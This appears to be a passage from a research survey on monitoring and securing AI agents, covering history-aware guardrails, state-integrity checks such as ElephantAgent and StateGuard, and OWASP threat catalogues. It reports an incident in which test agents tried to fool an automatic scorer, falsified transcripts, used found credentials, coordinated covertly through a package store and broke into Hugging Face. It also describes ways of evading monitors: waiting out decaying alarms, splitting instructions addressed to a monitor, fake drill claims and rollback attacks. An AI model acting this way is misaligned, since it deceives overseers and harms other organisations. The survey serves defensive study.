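Within that scope, the largest model performed well as measured by F₁, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the team's own tests in 133 languages, it scored 97 per cent on requests and 98 per cent on responses, compared with 85 and 91 per cent for the best competing guardrail. On samples from five public datasets, it scored 91 per cent, compared with 85 per cent.

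The published figures imply that the largest model wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of harmless requests in the team's own test and about a third in the test from public datasets. Those datasets are collections of attacks, so their harmless samples are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Even so, a company that expects a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent could see a much higher one.

These scores don't show how well the guardrail handles attacks spread over several steps. The team kept a public sample only if a single message revealed the risk, and reduced multi-turn attacks to the message that carried the danger. It acknowledges that the guardrail can't detect gradual goal hijacking or cascading tool-call failures. It also warns that its results may be inflated, because the same people wrote the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three tests.

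The guardrail takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per request, or 3.6 to 7.2 seconds in a slower mode that writes out an explanation. Both modes are stateless, so these timings don't show how long it would take to check history. A check that looks up a running total could also be fast. The better argument for this design is that most attackers lack the patience or access to reword a message until it passes, so a fast, simple filter will stop many of them. A company could then keep history only for actions that would do serious harm in combination.

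### When one complete history isn't enough

A monitor can miss some violations even if it reads everything an agent did in a run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant proposes slot 11. Both proposed slots are free, so neither run breaks a rule. But if the proposal depends on the hidden reason, a recipient who sees enough proposals can learn something about the interviews.

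The researchers proved that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations. They also tested nine language models on such cases. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked none of 30 trials and the ninth blocked three. When they saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials and the other caught it in 17. All nine had blocked an obvious injection every time, so they weren't simply lenient.

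A session check misses these cases, and only a check that compares sessions can catch them. Pandey and colleagues found no such check in the six guardrail designs they surveyed. Another solution is to withhold the reasons from the assistant so that its proposals can't depend on them, but the assistant would also lose any legitimate use of that information. The leak may be rare in practice, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't produce it in any of 80 trials designed to provoke it.

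### What keeping a record costs

In CSTM-Bench, the two detectors that read across sessions raised fewer false alarms than the per-session judge, although people often expect history to add them. Azarafrooz attributes the coreset reader's low count to its filter, which leaves less material that could be mistaken for an attack. The bigger problem with using history is that a mistaken suspicion can persist after the request that caused it.

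Wu and colleagues tested how long a monitor should keep blocking sensitive actions after a suspicious event. Their system gave the event a risk score of 0.8 and blocked those actions while the score was 0.5 or higher. When the score shrank by 30 per cent a round, it was 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two, and an attacker who waited two rounds succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the score never shrank, the attacker never succeeded, but the system had no way to clear a suspicion. In a test of this permanent block, no run completed all of its legitimate tasks, so somebody has to be able to review an alarm and lift it.

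A wrong record can also directly block correct actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that refuses actions that conflict with the recorded state of a task, even when the record is wrong.

Delay and expense grow with the length of the record. *AgentTrust* (2026) puts a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code at more than 100,000 tokens, and says that most guardrails in production check one call at a time. That partly supports Azarafrooz's claim about memoryless guardrails, as a description of what companies run. Suppose a session has 200 steps of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each step once processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads everything at every step processes

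500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens,

or about a hundred times as many. Caching can avoid much of this, and *AgentTrust* proposes reusing earlier results and examining only what has changed.

An operator whose log no longer fits in the model's context window will probably drop the oldest messages, which is where a slow attack begins. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies in theory how small a record can be. A summary is good enough if no history where answering could lead to harm has the same summary as one where it couldn't. With such a summary, a defender can prevent every failure and still be helpful, provided honest users never need an answer that would be unsafe in context. A running total might be enough for payments to one account, but in a mosaic attack nobody knows in advance which facts will matter together.

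A small record is also better for privacy. A counter of payments reveals little, but the coreset reader stores the original text of the most unusual messages. In a customer-support system, customers could well have written about an illness or a divorce in these messages. Keeping them across sessions may conflict with the retention limits that OWASP recommends for agents' memories, since the monitor would hold text that the agent had deleted. However, if a company deletes everything after 30 days to protect its customers, the monitor can't connect an attacker's later requests to the deleted ones.

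Finally, the record gives attackers a new target. CSTM-Bench includes messages that look harmless one at a time but form an instruction to the monitor when it reads them together. In other scenarios, the attacker finishes the attack, then adds a session that claims it was an authorised drill and asks the monitor to withdraw its alarm. The monitor can't verify that claim from the messages, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alarm as a missed attack. An instruction split over several messages can't manipulate a guardrail that reads them one at a time, though a single message still may.

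### Have outsiders tested monitors that use history?

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the people who built the monitors. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) run each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system, observe its effects, and apply rules that take earlier effects into account. They report blocking every attack within the monitor's scope, with false alarms on under 5 per cent of harmless runs. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to check actions before execution as well as completed runs. The model cut the average attack success rate by 77 per cent, and agents' task performance fell by 2.8 points.

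Attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Wu and colleagues' system, compared with 88 per cent or more against the alternatives. However, they designed each of the five attack types to violate a rule that one component enforces. When they removed that component, the corresponding attack type succeeded almost every time. The test shows that the components work as intended, but not how well the system would stop attacks that others designed.

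The Ant Group team tested two versions of AgentDoG, a rival guardrail built to diagnose whole runs, but gave them only single messages. The older version's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it judges a run. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmark results for whole runs, in which even the leading models reached an F₁ of only 76.7 per cent when sorting safe runs from unsafe ones.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to an independent test. It audits how published detectors perform on rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and other benchmarks. One monitor it examines receives the name and arguments of each tool call but not the tool's output, so the injected text never reaches it. The monitor scores a run by its most suspicious step, so ten mildly suspicious steps count no more than one unless each step's score already reflects the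 earlier steps.

When attacks are rare, even a monitor that performs well can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 runs in 10,010 are attacks, a monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest raises 510 alarms, of which 500 are false. Developers often test monitors on data in which attacks are far more common. In CSTM-Bench, for example, attacks make up nearly half of the scenarios.

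## What would it take to check that an agent's stored state is sound?

A monitor that reads every request an agent handles will still miss a change that someone makes to the agent's files while the agent is switched off. Checking the files directly could catch this, but the check has to establish whether anything changed the state outside the authorised path, which for most agents is the agent's own software saving its work. It also has to establish whether any change made through the authorised path was harmful. For example, if an agent records a customer's lie in the ordinary way, its memory is wrong even though nobody has tampered with it.

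A continuity check can detect tampering with an agent's stored state, but not harmful changes that the agent made itself. Two research systems from 2026 show how far checks for each problem can go. ElephantAgent checks for tampering, and StateGuard checks for the agent's own harmful changes.

### How ElephantAgent detects tampering

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol covering the stored material an agent relies on for its decisions, including its tools' descriptions and permissions, its standing instructions, the record of its conversations and tool results, and its own notes. It leaves out ordinary work files such as logs because other programs constantly rewrite them.

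The protocol adds two components to an agent. The Context Guard runs alongside the agent and calculates a hash of the protected state. The State Continuity Module runs on other machines and keeps a numbered list of these hashes, to which it can only add. It never receives the memories themselves. When a user sends a query, the components work through these steps:

1. The Context Guard loads the current tool descriptions and memory and calculates their hash.
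2. It asks the Module for the latest entry on the list and sends a fresh random number with the question. The Module signs its answer together with that number, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
3. The Guard compares the Module's step number and hash with its own. If either differs, it stops the query before the model receives anything.
4. If both match, the agent does its work from the copy that the Guard has just checked.
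5. The Guard then works out what the new state will be and sends its hash to the Module. The Module accepts the entry only if its number is exactly one higher than the last.
6. Once the Guard has a signed receipt, it saves the new state.

The researchers' main example is a rollback, in which an attacker restores an old version of the state. An organisation's instruction file first approves an outside vendor's tool, Reviewer-A, for security reviews. A later version bars Reviewer-A from confidential code and names an internal tool instead. The attacker stops the agent, puts the earlier version back and restarts the agent. Every word in the restored file is genuine, so a filter for malicious text would find nothing. ElephantAgent stops the query because the restored state doesn't match the latest entry on the Module's list.

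People sometimes need to edit these files by hand, and the Guard can't distinguish these edits from tampering. The user therefore has to approve each edit, and the approval covers only one exact change, with the text before and after it.

### Three writes and a chain of hashes

A chained hash is a simpler way to get a similar result. Each new hash depends on the new entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry and their order. ElephantAgent hashes the whole state each time, but Jin and colleagues suggest using a chain to reduce computation.

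Suppose a travel agent has stored three numbers: a standard fare of 240, a limit of 500 on what it may spend without asking, and a later reduction of that limit to 300. A toy hash is enough to show the principle. With h₀ = 1 and mₙ as the *n*th number stored, let

hₙ = (31hₙ₋₁ + mₙ) mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. The three writes give 271, 925 and 62, and a protected record elsewhere holds the last value, 62.

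| What happened | Entries in the store | Hash of the store | Protected record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 240, 500, 300 | 62 | 62 | Pass |
| An attacker edits the fare in the database | 0, 500, 300 | 726 | 62 | Stop |
| An attacker restores the copy from before the third write | 240, 500 | 925 | 62 | Stop |
| An attacker copies the old limit to the end | 240, 500, 300, 500 | 428 | 62 | Stop |
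| A customer persuades the agent that the fare is 0 | 0, 500, 300 | 726 | 726 | Pass |

The second and last rows have the same entries in the store. The check stops the agent in the second row but lets it continue in the last, because there the agent wrote the false fare itself and the protected record was updated to match. The check does not test whether a fare of 0 is plausible.

The record also has to be kept somewhere the attacker can't reach. If it were in the same folder as the store, the attacker in the third row could restore both from the same backup. The record would then contain 925, and the check would pass.

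A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. With the toy version, an attacker could find a matching set of numbers in minutes.

### What ElephantAgent has to trust

Jin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their protocol releases only the latest authorised state to the agent. The agent, the Guard and the Module all run in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. An attacker who broke that isolation could bypass the check. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the language model, though the model may still be fooled by what it reads.

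The user also has to be careful when approving the state that the protocol starts from, because ElephantAgent will preserve any false fare already in it.

Another assumption is that nothing reaches the model without passing through the Guard. Enforcing this took considerable work in the test system, which the team built on an open-source agent called DeepSeek Harness. The Guard has about 12,000 lines of code. The original software also did other work after a plugin inspected a request and before sending it, which left time for someone to change a tool. In four controlled tests, the changed tool got through every time until the team added a final check at the point of sending.

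### Tests against other defences

The researchers compared ElephantAgent with five other defences on two attacks, using the same language model and ten trials of each attack. In the first, a "rug pull", the supplier of a tool changes the tool's description after it has been approved, adding a hidden instruction to send out confidential notes. The second was the rollback to Reviewer-A. The table shows the number of trials in which confidential material reached the attacker.

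| System | How it works | Leaks, rug pull | Leaks, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signs each memory and tracks what it came from | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Checks conclusions drawn from memories for consistency | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ACE | Plans from trusted input and checks where information would go | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tool pinning | Stores a hash of each approved tool description | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
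| Tool Result Parsing | Extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Harness alone | No added defence | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Harness with ElephantAgent | Compares the state with the latest authorised hash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rollback results are more useful for the catalogues because OWASP's Playbook 2 recommends cryptographic validation of long-term memory. MemLineage does this by signing every entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures when the attacker restored them. Tool pinning failed because the rollback restored the old pins along with the old instructions. A-MemGuard prevented three leaks when its consistency check happened to flag the old policy as unsafe for the task.

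The rug-pull results are harder to interpret. The agent with no added defence leaked less often than agents with MemLineage, A-MemGuard or Tool Result Parsing. The defences probably didn't increase leakage, because they ran in their own software with their own settings and the results aren't directly comparable. MemLineage and A-MemGuard are also designed to protect memory, whereas a rug pull changes a tool description. The researchers had to use someone else's implementation of MemLineage because its developers hadn't released their code.

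Both attacks break continuity, which is what ElephantAgent checks. Its perfect score shows that the implementation works, but not that ElephantAgent is a better defence than ACE against attacks in general. The team also attacked ElephantAgent's own components in 14 ways, for instance by impersonating the Module or crashing the Guard halfway through an update, and all 140 attempts failed.

On five coding tasks, ElephantAgent added only 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per run, or 2 to 7 per cent after the researchers removed variation in the model's own speed. The delay grows with the size of the state because the Guard hashes all of it. In a separate test, each step took 45 milliseconds with 733 kilobytes of state and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 kilobytes, compared with 22 or 23 milliseconds without ElephantAgent.

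These timings come from machines in one data centre, and a Module further away would take longer to answer. Availability may matter more than speed, since the agent stops if it can't reach the Module. In the test, the Module ran as five copies and needed at least three of them running. Three of the five shared one machine, so a fault in that machine would have stopped every query until someone replaced the missing copies.

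### When the agent makes the harmful change

ElephantAgent treats every write that goes through the agent's normal workflow as authorised. This rule avoids the false alarms that AIDE raised in Chen and colleagues' test. With ElephantAgent, all 50 coding runs finished successfully, including ten in which the user had approved a change to the instructions. But it would probably also let through most of Chen and colleagues' attacks in which a poisoned message led the model to change its own files.

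Jin and colleagues also tested this kind of case by hiding an instruction in a software advisory that the agent had to read. ElephantAgent saved the instruction as part of the conversation in all ten trials. The protocol helps afterwards, because its list of hashes lets an investigator confirm that saved copies of earlier states are genuine. The researchers gave the verified history to another model, GPT-6 Astra, and asked where the unwanted instruction had first appeared. It identified the right step in all ten cases and raised no alarm in ten clean sessions. The system then restored the last clean copy in about two seconds.

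This was an easy test for the investigator because each session had only five recorded steps and the advisory contained an explicit instruction. A false fare would be harder to spot, since it doesn't look like an instruction and might be one of thousands of entries.

### Ordinary conversations that loosen an agent's defaults

Harmful writes can also happen without an attacker. A user in a hurry may tell an agent to send one email without checking first, and the agent may record that this user doesn't want to be asked. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how often everyday conversations leave such changes in an agent's long-term files.

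They used GPT-5.4 to write 70 conversations of 24 turns, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran them on OpenClaw with four different models. They also made four versions of each conversation with one injected message, such as a false note from a tool. After each conversation they scored the changes to the agent's files. A change to a file could score from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: whether it weakened the need for the user's approval, widened the use of tools, or let the agent skip safety checks. The researchers averaged the three scores, multiplied the result by 1, 2 or 3 according to the file's importance, and added up the files. For example, a change to the main memory file with scores of 2, 2 and 1 would count as

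3 × (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 5.

| Model | Ordinary conversations | Lowest average with an injection | Highest average with an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 4.96 |

The ordinary conversations scored nearly as high as the worst injections, and higher than at least one type of injection on every model. Most of the risky changes were in the agent's memory files. So an agent's defaults can become less safe without any malicious message for a filter to find.

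Xu and colleagues built the conversations around seven patterns, though, rather than randomly sampling what people say to their assistants. One pattern is "confirmation erosion", in which the need for the user's approval gradually weakens. As a check, they took 50 harmless conversations from two public collections of real chats and expanded each to 24 turns. The scores were lower, but all four models still made some risky changes.

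The score also measures what an agent wrote down, which the agent might not act on later. When seven people judged 40 of the changes, the score caught 87 per cent of the changes that most of the judges considered risky, but it often flagged changes they considered minor. The true amount of drift is probably lower than the table shows.

### How StateGuard reviews changes

StateGuard, from the same researchers, compares the agent's long-term files before and after each interaction. Another model reviews every changed passage, and StateGuard restores the earlier text if the change is flagged as risky. The review can use one model or a majority vote of three, and its prompt can contain a general question about future harm or specific questions about approval, tools and autonomy.

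The researchers also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The ranges below cover the four agent models.

| Reviewer | Risky changes missed | Harmless changes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 90–96% | 1–9% |
| One model, general question | 14–17% | 54–60% |
| Three models, general question | 10–13% | 52–61% |
| One model, specific questions | 7–8% | 48–59% |
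| Three models, specific questions | 4–5% | 49–61% |

With three models and specific questions, StateGuard caught about 95 per cent of risky changes and reduced the average harm score to between 0.03 and 0.14. It cost less than half a US cent per conversation. The perplexity filter flagged risky changes only slightly more often than harmless ones, because text that loosens an agent's defaults reads like any other note.

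The false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 20 are risky. If StateGuard catches 95 per cent of the risky changes and reverses 60 per cent of the others, it will undo 19 risky changes and 48 harmless ones, leaving 32 of the 80 harmless changes in place. An agent that saved nothing would have a harm score of zero, so a score near zero is impressive only if the agent also remembers most of what it should.

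Xu and colleagues consider this rate acceptable for a system that puts safety first, and suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes. In the example above, the user would get 67 questions for every 100 changes, and would probably soon start approving changes without reading them. The user may also be the wrong person to ask, since the user's own requests loosened the defaults.

StateGuard is also weak against gradual changes, because it compares the new files with the previous version and each small change could look harmless on its own, as in the purchasing example. The researchers reset the agent's files after every conversation, so they didn't test changes that build up over several conversations. StateGuard also reviews added lines, so it might miss an agent deleting a rule such as "always ask before paying".

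### Using both checks together

A company could use both systems, but StateGuard's review would have to take place before ElephantAgent's Guard sends the new hash to the Module. If StateGuard restored an old passage after ElephantAgent had recorded the new one, the files would no longer match the latest hash, and ElephantAgent would treat the repair as tampering. ElephantAgent already works out the new state before saving it, so the review would fit naturally there. Neither team has tested the combination.

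ElephantAgent and StateGuard together might still miss the travel agent's false fare. ElephantAgent would accept the fare because the agent wrote it through the authorised path. StateGuard's specific questions don't cover the fare because it doesn't change the agent's permissions, tools or autonomy, though the general question about future harm might. Catching the error would still require comparing the fare with the airline's price list.

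### Do OWASP's newer documents require such checks?

OWASP has recently moved from listing threats towards telling developers how to build and control agents. The broadest of its new documents is *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026, a voluntary guide for developers, security architects and defenders. According to OWASP's summary, it covers secure architectures, threat mitigation, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and testing. The summary doesn't mention memory or stored state, though several of these subjects could include them.

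The Agent Control Standard is closer to something a buyer could write into a contract. In September 2026 OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project and would extend the project's guidance towards enforcement while agents are running. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how companies can enforce safety policies through them. A hook is a point where the agent's software pauses and lets another program step in.

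*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, lists hooks that include tool calls, memory reads and writes, document retrieval and the starting of sub-agents. At each hook, a separate "guardian agent" can allow the action, refuse it, change it, ask about it or defer it. The guardian can receive earlier turns of the conversation, so it can run session checks as well as stateless ones.

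With these hooks, a review like StateGuard's could run when the agent writes to memory, and a continuity check could run when it reads from memory. The read hook is particularly important for detecting tampering, because an attacker who edits the database directly never triggers the write hook. But the hooks only make checks possible, and a guardian could use them and still approve every write.

Draft conformance rules for version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard separate a mandatory core from optional profiles. Provenance for individual fields, cryptographic signatures and stronger audit chains are all optional, so a product could conform without recording where a memory came from. Even signatures and audit chains wouldn't be enough for a continuity check, as the rollback of MemLineage showed. The standard would also have to specify which state the check covers, where to keep the reference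 record, who may approve changes to that record, and what the agent must do when its state doesn't match it.

Some of the enforcement may also take a long time to arrive. A roadmap for the Agent Control Standard defers support for refusing and modifying actions in the MCP and A2A protocols to the standard's third version.

Of the three, only Agent Memory Guard comes with a working continuity check, and that check covers only entries that should never change. OWASP's *Other Projects* lists Agent Memory Guard as an incubator project, OWASP's category for early-stage work. The project's description calls it the reference implementation for ASI06 and says it can also detect entries that change unusually fast, which is a history check. It can save and restore copies of the memory, but the description doesn't say that these copies, or the hashes, must be kept out of an attacker's reach.

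Help Net Security reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks on the project's own benchmark and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. With so few harmless entries, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 18 per cent would still raise none about one time in twenty. Two of the missed attacks were access keys one or more characters longer than the pattern the tool searches for. The third was an entry of 58,913 bytes, just under the size limit. According to the report, a separate rule that flags any entry that grows tenfold would have caught it in real use, but each test started with an empty memory, so there was no earlier size to compare with.

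The same limitation applies to the tool's use of history, since none of the 55 tests supplied any. The benchmark's four kinds of attack were injected instructions, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and oversized entries, and a short note giving the wrong fare is none of these. In a later post on GitHub, the project reported a detection rate of 94.2 per cent for version 0.3.0 with machine learning switched on. Someone replied that scanning memories as the agent writes them catches the most obvious attacks, but a second defence is needed for those that get past the scanner.

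## What do the catalogues leave out, judged by comparisons and by the incidents of 2026?

Agent Memory Guard's benchmark contained only the kinds of attack its developers had thought of. Threat catalogues have a similar limitation, because contributors can list only threats that have occurred to them. Comparing the catalogues with a longer list can reveal missing threats. Trying to classify a real incident can too, and it also shows whether an entry that seems clear still works for a messy case.

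### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) takes the first approach. Three researchers at Crew Scaler, an American organisation seeking non-profit status, wrote it in response to a request for information from NIST.

The study began with an 86-chapter description of how companies build agent systems. A generative AI model used the description to propose about 1,700 candidate threats, covering each component. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, including memory poisoning, trust exploitation, and identity and provenance. The study scores 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale, for a total of 3,088 scores.

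OWASP's agentic security documents had the highest coverage score, at 65.3 per cent. They also led on threats that arise during design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on development and operation. The worst-covered category was non-determinism, where an agent may act differently each time it gets the same input. It averaged 1.231 across the 16 frameworks and data leakage averaged 1.340, both below the minimum of 2 that the researchers expected. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

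OWASP's 65.3 per cent is easy to misread. The researchers also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. If both statements referred to the share of threats covered, they couldn't both be true, because an overall share can't be higher than the share in the best category. The likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and that 65.3 per cent is OWASP's share of the maximum points. Its average score would then be

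3 × 0.653 ≈ 1.96.

On such a scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33 per cent. Moving the bottom of the scale to zero gives

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.48,

so OWASP would cover a little under half of the list. The same adjustment gives the 16 frameworks an average of about 12 per cent for non-determinism and 17 per cent for data leakage.

The scores also depend on who gave them and what counts as coverage. The paper's method section doesn't name the scorers or explain what a framework must do to earn a 2 instead of a 1. A catalogue that mentions a threat once might therefore score as well as one that recommends a tested control. The Five Eyes guidance includes goal drift in a list of things to monitor but never describes a slow attack on an agent's goal. Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether that is partial coverage or none.

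The list of threats has problems too. Two of its entries describe coding suggestions that run tools without the user noticing, so a catalogue that omits this loses points twice. Another entry covers malicious code that hijacks keyboard shortcuts in an approval window, which is mostly an ordinary interface security problem. The researchers also told the model to propose only threats that differ from those already documented for single AI systems. This suits their subject but disadvantages any framework that focuses on single agents.

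OWASP's first place is still plausible, since its playbooks are much more detailed than most of the other guidance. The low score for data leakage also fits OWASP's headings. None of the 17 threats in its taxonomy or the ten entries in its Top 10 for agents is named for leakage, although several can lead to it. A team looking for an attack like Azarafrooz's example, in which a secret passes through a weekly digest before it leaves the company, would have to search under memory, tools and communication.

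### Two supposed gaps in MITRE ATLAS

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* also claims that most existing frameworks assume stateless execution and clear trust boundaries. It counts MITRE ATLAS among the frameworks that practitioners now use. If the claim applied to ATLAS, the catalogue would leave out attacks that persist across sessions and attacks on chains of delegation.

In the current version of ATLAS, MITRE's entries on poisoned memory and agent configuration both cover changes that outlast a session, so the first half of the claim is wrong for ATLAS. A narrower gap remains because ATLAS has no separate entry for memory that several agents share. An analyst can therefore record that an attacker poisoned a memory but not that four other agents relied on it.

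The criticism about delegation is stronger. ATLAS covers stolen credentials and the misuse of an agent's tools, but it apparently has no technique for one agent wrongly accepting authority from another. In Snyk's example, an analyst could record that Jake obtained OpsBot's credentials, but not that the attack worked because OpsBot trusted a request on the grounds that another agent had sent it. MITRE adds techniques often, so anyone who repeats either criticism should say which version of ATLAS they checked.

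### What can incidents tell us about the Top 10?

In June 2026, OWASP published version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the previous year's edition described plausible threats, while the new one cites published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. This evidence is clearly better than what OWASP offered at the launch of the Top 10, when it named no incident for four of the ten entries.

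OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten entries. This suggests that the entries are less independent than a numbered list implies, and that reducing injection could help with more than half of them. It doesn't mean that injection caused 60 per cent of incidents, because some entries may have far more incidents than others. Help Net Security would need a count of incidents by cause to support its headline. Its article opens with the example of LiteLLM, a compromised software package that people downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The attacker got in with a stolen publishing credential, and the article doesn't mention an injected prompt.

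Two of the other cases show how earlier events can mislead a control. A malicious tool package called postmark-mcp went through fifteen clean versions before its developer added a line that sent data out. A trust score based on past behaviour would have been high just when the package became dangerous. A vulnerability in Cursor, a coding tool, let an attacker poison the agent's working environment so that commands on the approved list did harm. Cursor ran those commands without asking the user, so the list made the attack easier. A stateless check would miss the attack because it examines only the command, not the earlier change to the environment that altered what the command did.

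The article also describes a design rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Without human approval, an agent may do only two of these three things: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The rule is simple enough for a team to apply while designing an agent, but if the team applies it to each session separately, it can miss risks carried over in the agent's memory. An agent could save a hidden instruction from a web page on Monday and follow it on Friday, in a session with access to private data and email but no untrusted web pages. The team would have to count the saved instruction as untrusted content for as long as the agent keeps it.

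Any collection of incidents also reflects what people disclose. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, and the workflow platform n8n has the most security advisories, with 57. A high count may mean poor security, or that many researchers examine the code and the developers publish the findings. An attack on the memory of a company's private customer-service agent is much less likely to become public. A low number of recorded cases of memory poisoning or cascading failure would therefore be weak evidence that these attacks and failures are rare.

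Even disclosed incidents can be hard to classify. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a ledger of 59 public incidents kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures, about 14, fully explained the root cause. For the rest, anyone assigning a catalogue code must infer at least part of what happened. Telling apart a hijacked goal, a poisoned memory and an agent that went wrong without an attacker may require a log that the disclosing company never published.

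OWASP's two lists classify the Replit agent's deletion of a database differently, but its latest account of the case suggests that the choice of category sometimes matters less than it seems. According to Help Net Security, OWASP emphasises in the June report that there was no attacker, but that one could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection. Restricting the agent's permission to delete the database would have helped in either case. OWASP concludes that companies shouldn't have separate safety and security teams for systems that act autonomously on production data.

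### Agents build a message board

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in July as an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. Stuck agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the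 tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would check their records and reject those answers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check. The information that the agents attacked another company to get would therefore not have improved their scores.

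The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at roughly $400,000. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier months comes from OpenAI alone.

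The table assigns the main parts of the incident to the catalogues, based on a comparison of the definitions. OWASP or the Five Eyes agencies might assign them differently.

| What the agents did | OWASP taxonomy | Top 10 for agents | Five Eyes guidance | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to fool the scorer | T7, under its definition without an attacker | ASI10 | Behaviour, under goal misalignment | Good |
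| Tried to falsify their own transcripts | T8 | No close counterpart | Accountability | Good, outside the Top 10 |
| Used shared credentials and others they found online | T3, T9 | ASI03 | Privilege | Fair |
| Adopted goals from other agents' messages | T12, T13 | ASI07, ASI10 | Structure, under communication and rogue agents | Fair |
| Drew hundreds of others into the attack | T13 is the closest | ASI08, ASI10 | Structure, under rogue agents | Fair |
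| Stored information for one another outside any designed memory | T1 is the closest | ASI06 is the closest | No heading | Poor |

The second row matters for any control that relies on history. According to METR, agents falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A team that used only the Top 10 would find no entry for this kind of falsification.

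### An attack with no outside attacker

Most OWASP entries describe an outsider manipulating an agent, which did not happen in this case. ASI10 fits because its broader descriptions allow for an agent that goes wrong by itself, but it covers so much that it does little to identify which control was missing.

The classification also depends on whose system a team is defending. For Hugging Face, the incident was an intrusion through exposed credentials and software flaws. A catalogue of attackers' techniques suits that well, and it matters little that the intruders were agents. For OpenAI, the same events were a failure of its own system. Microsoft's way of dividing failures has a similar difficulty, since the agents' behaviour looks like a safety failure at OpenAI and a loss of confidentiality at Hugging Face.

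Messages between the agents are even harder to classify. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it shouldn't harm a real system and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, but the sender wasn't acting for an attacker and shared the recipient's aim of passing the test. A signature would only have confirmed that the message came from a genuine agent, and a vote among the agents on the board might well have favoured going ahead.

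The spread doesn't quite match a cascading failure either. Much of what spread was accurate information about how to get further, so a check for false statements would not have caught it. The agents should not have shared the plan. One agent became an unofficial coordinator, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with this agent. OpenAI had not designed a coordinating agent into the test, so nobody had a reason to watch it more closely than the others.

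### State that nobody had designed

Teams using OWASP's taxonomy must answer whether their system relies on several interacting agents. OpenAI's test was not designed to, so a team would have correctly answered no and skipped T12, T13 and T14, the three threats about interaction between agents. The question about stored memory has the same weakness. OpenAI says that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note as a form of external memory and another agent noticed it. The software package store was never meant to serve as memory, so a team would have had no reason to apply Playbook 2 to it.

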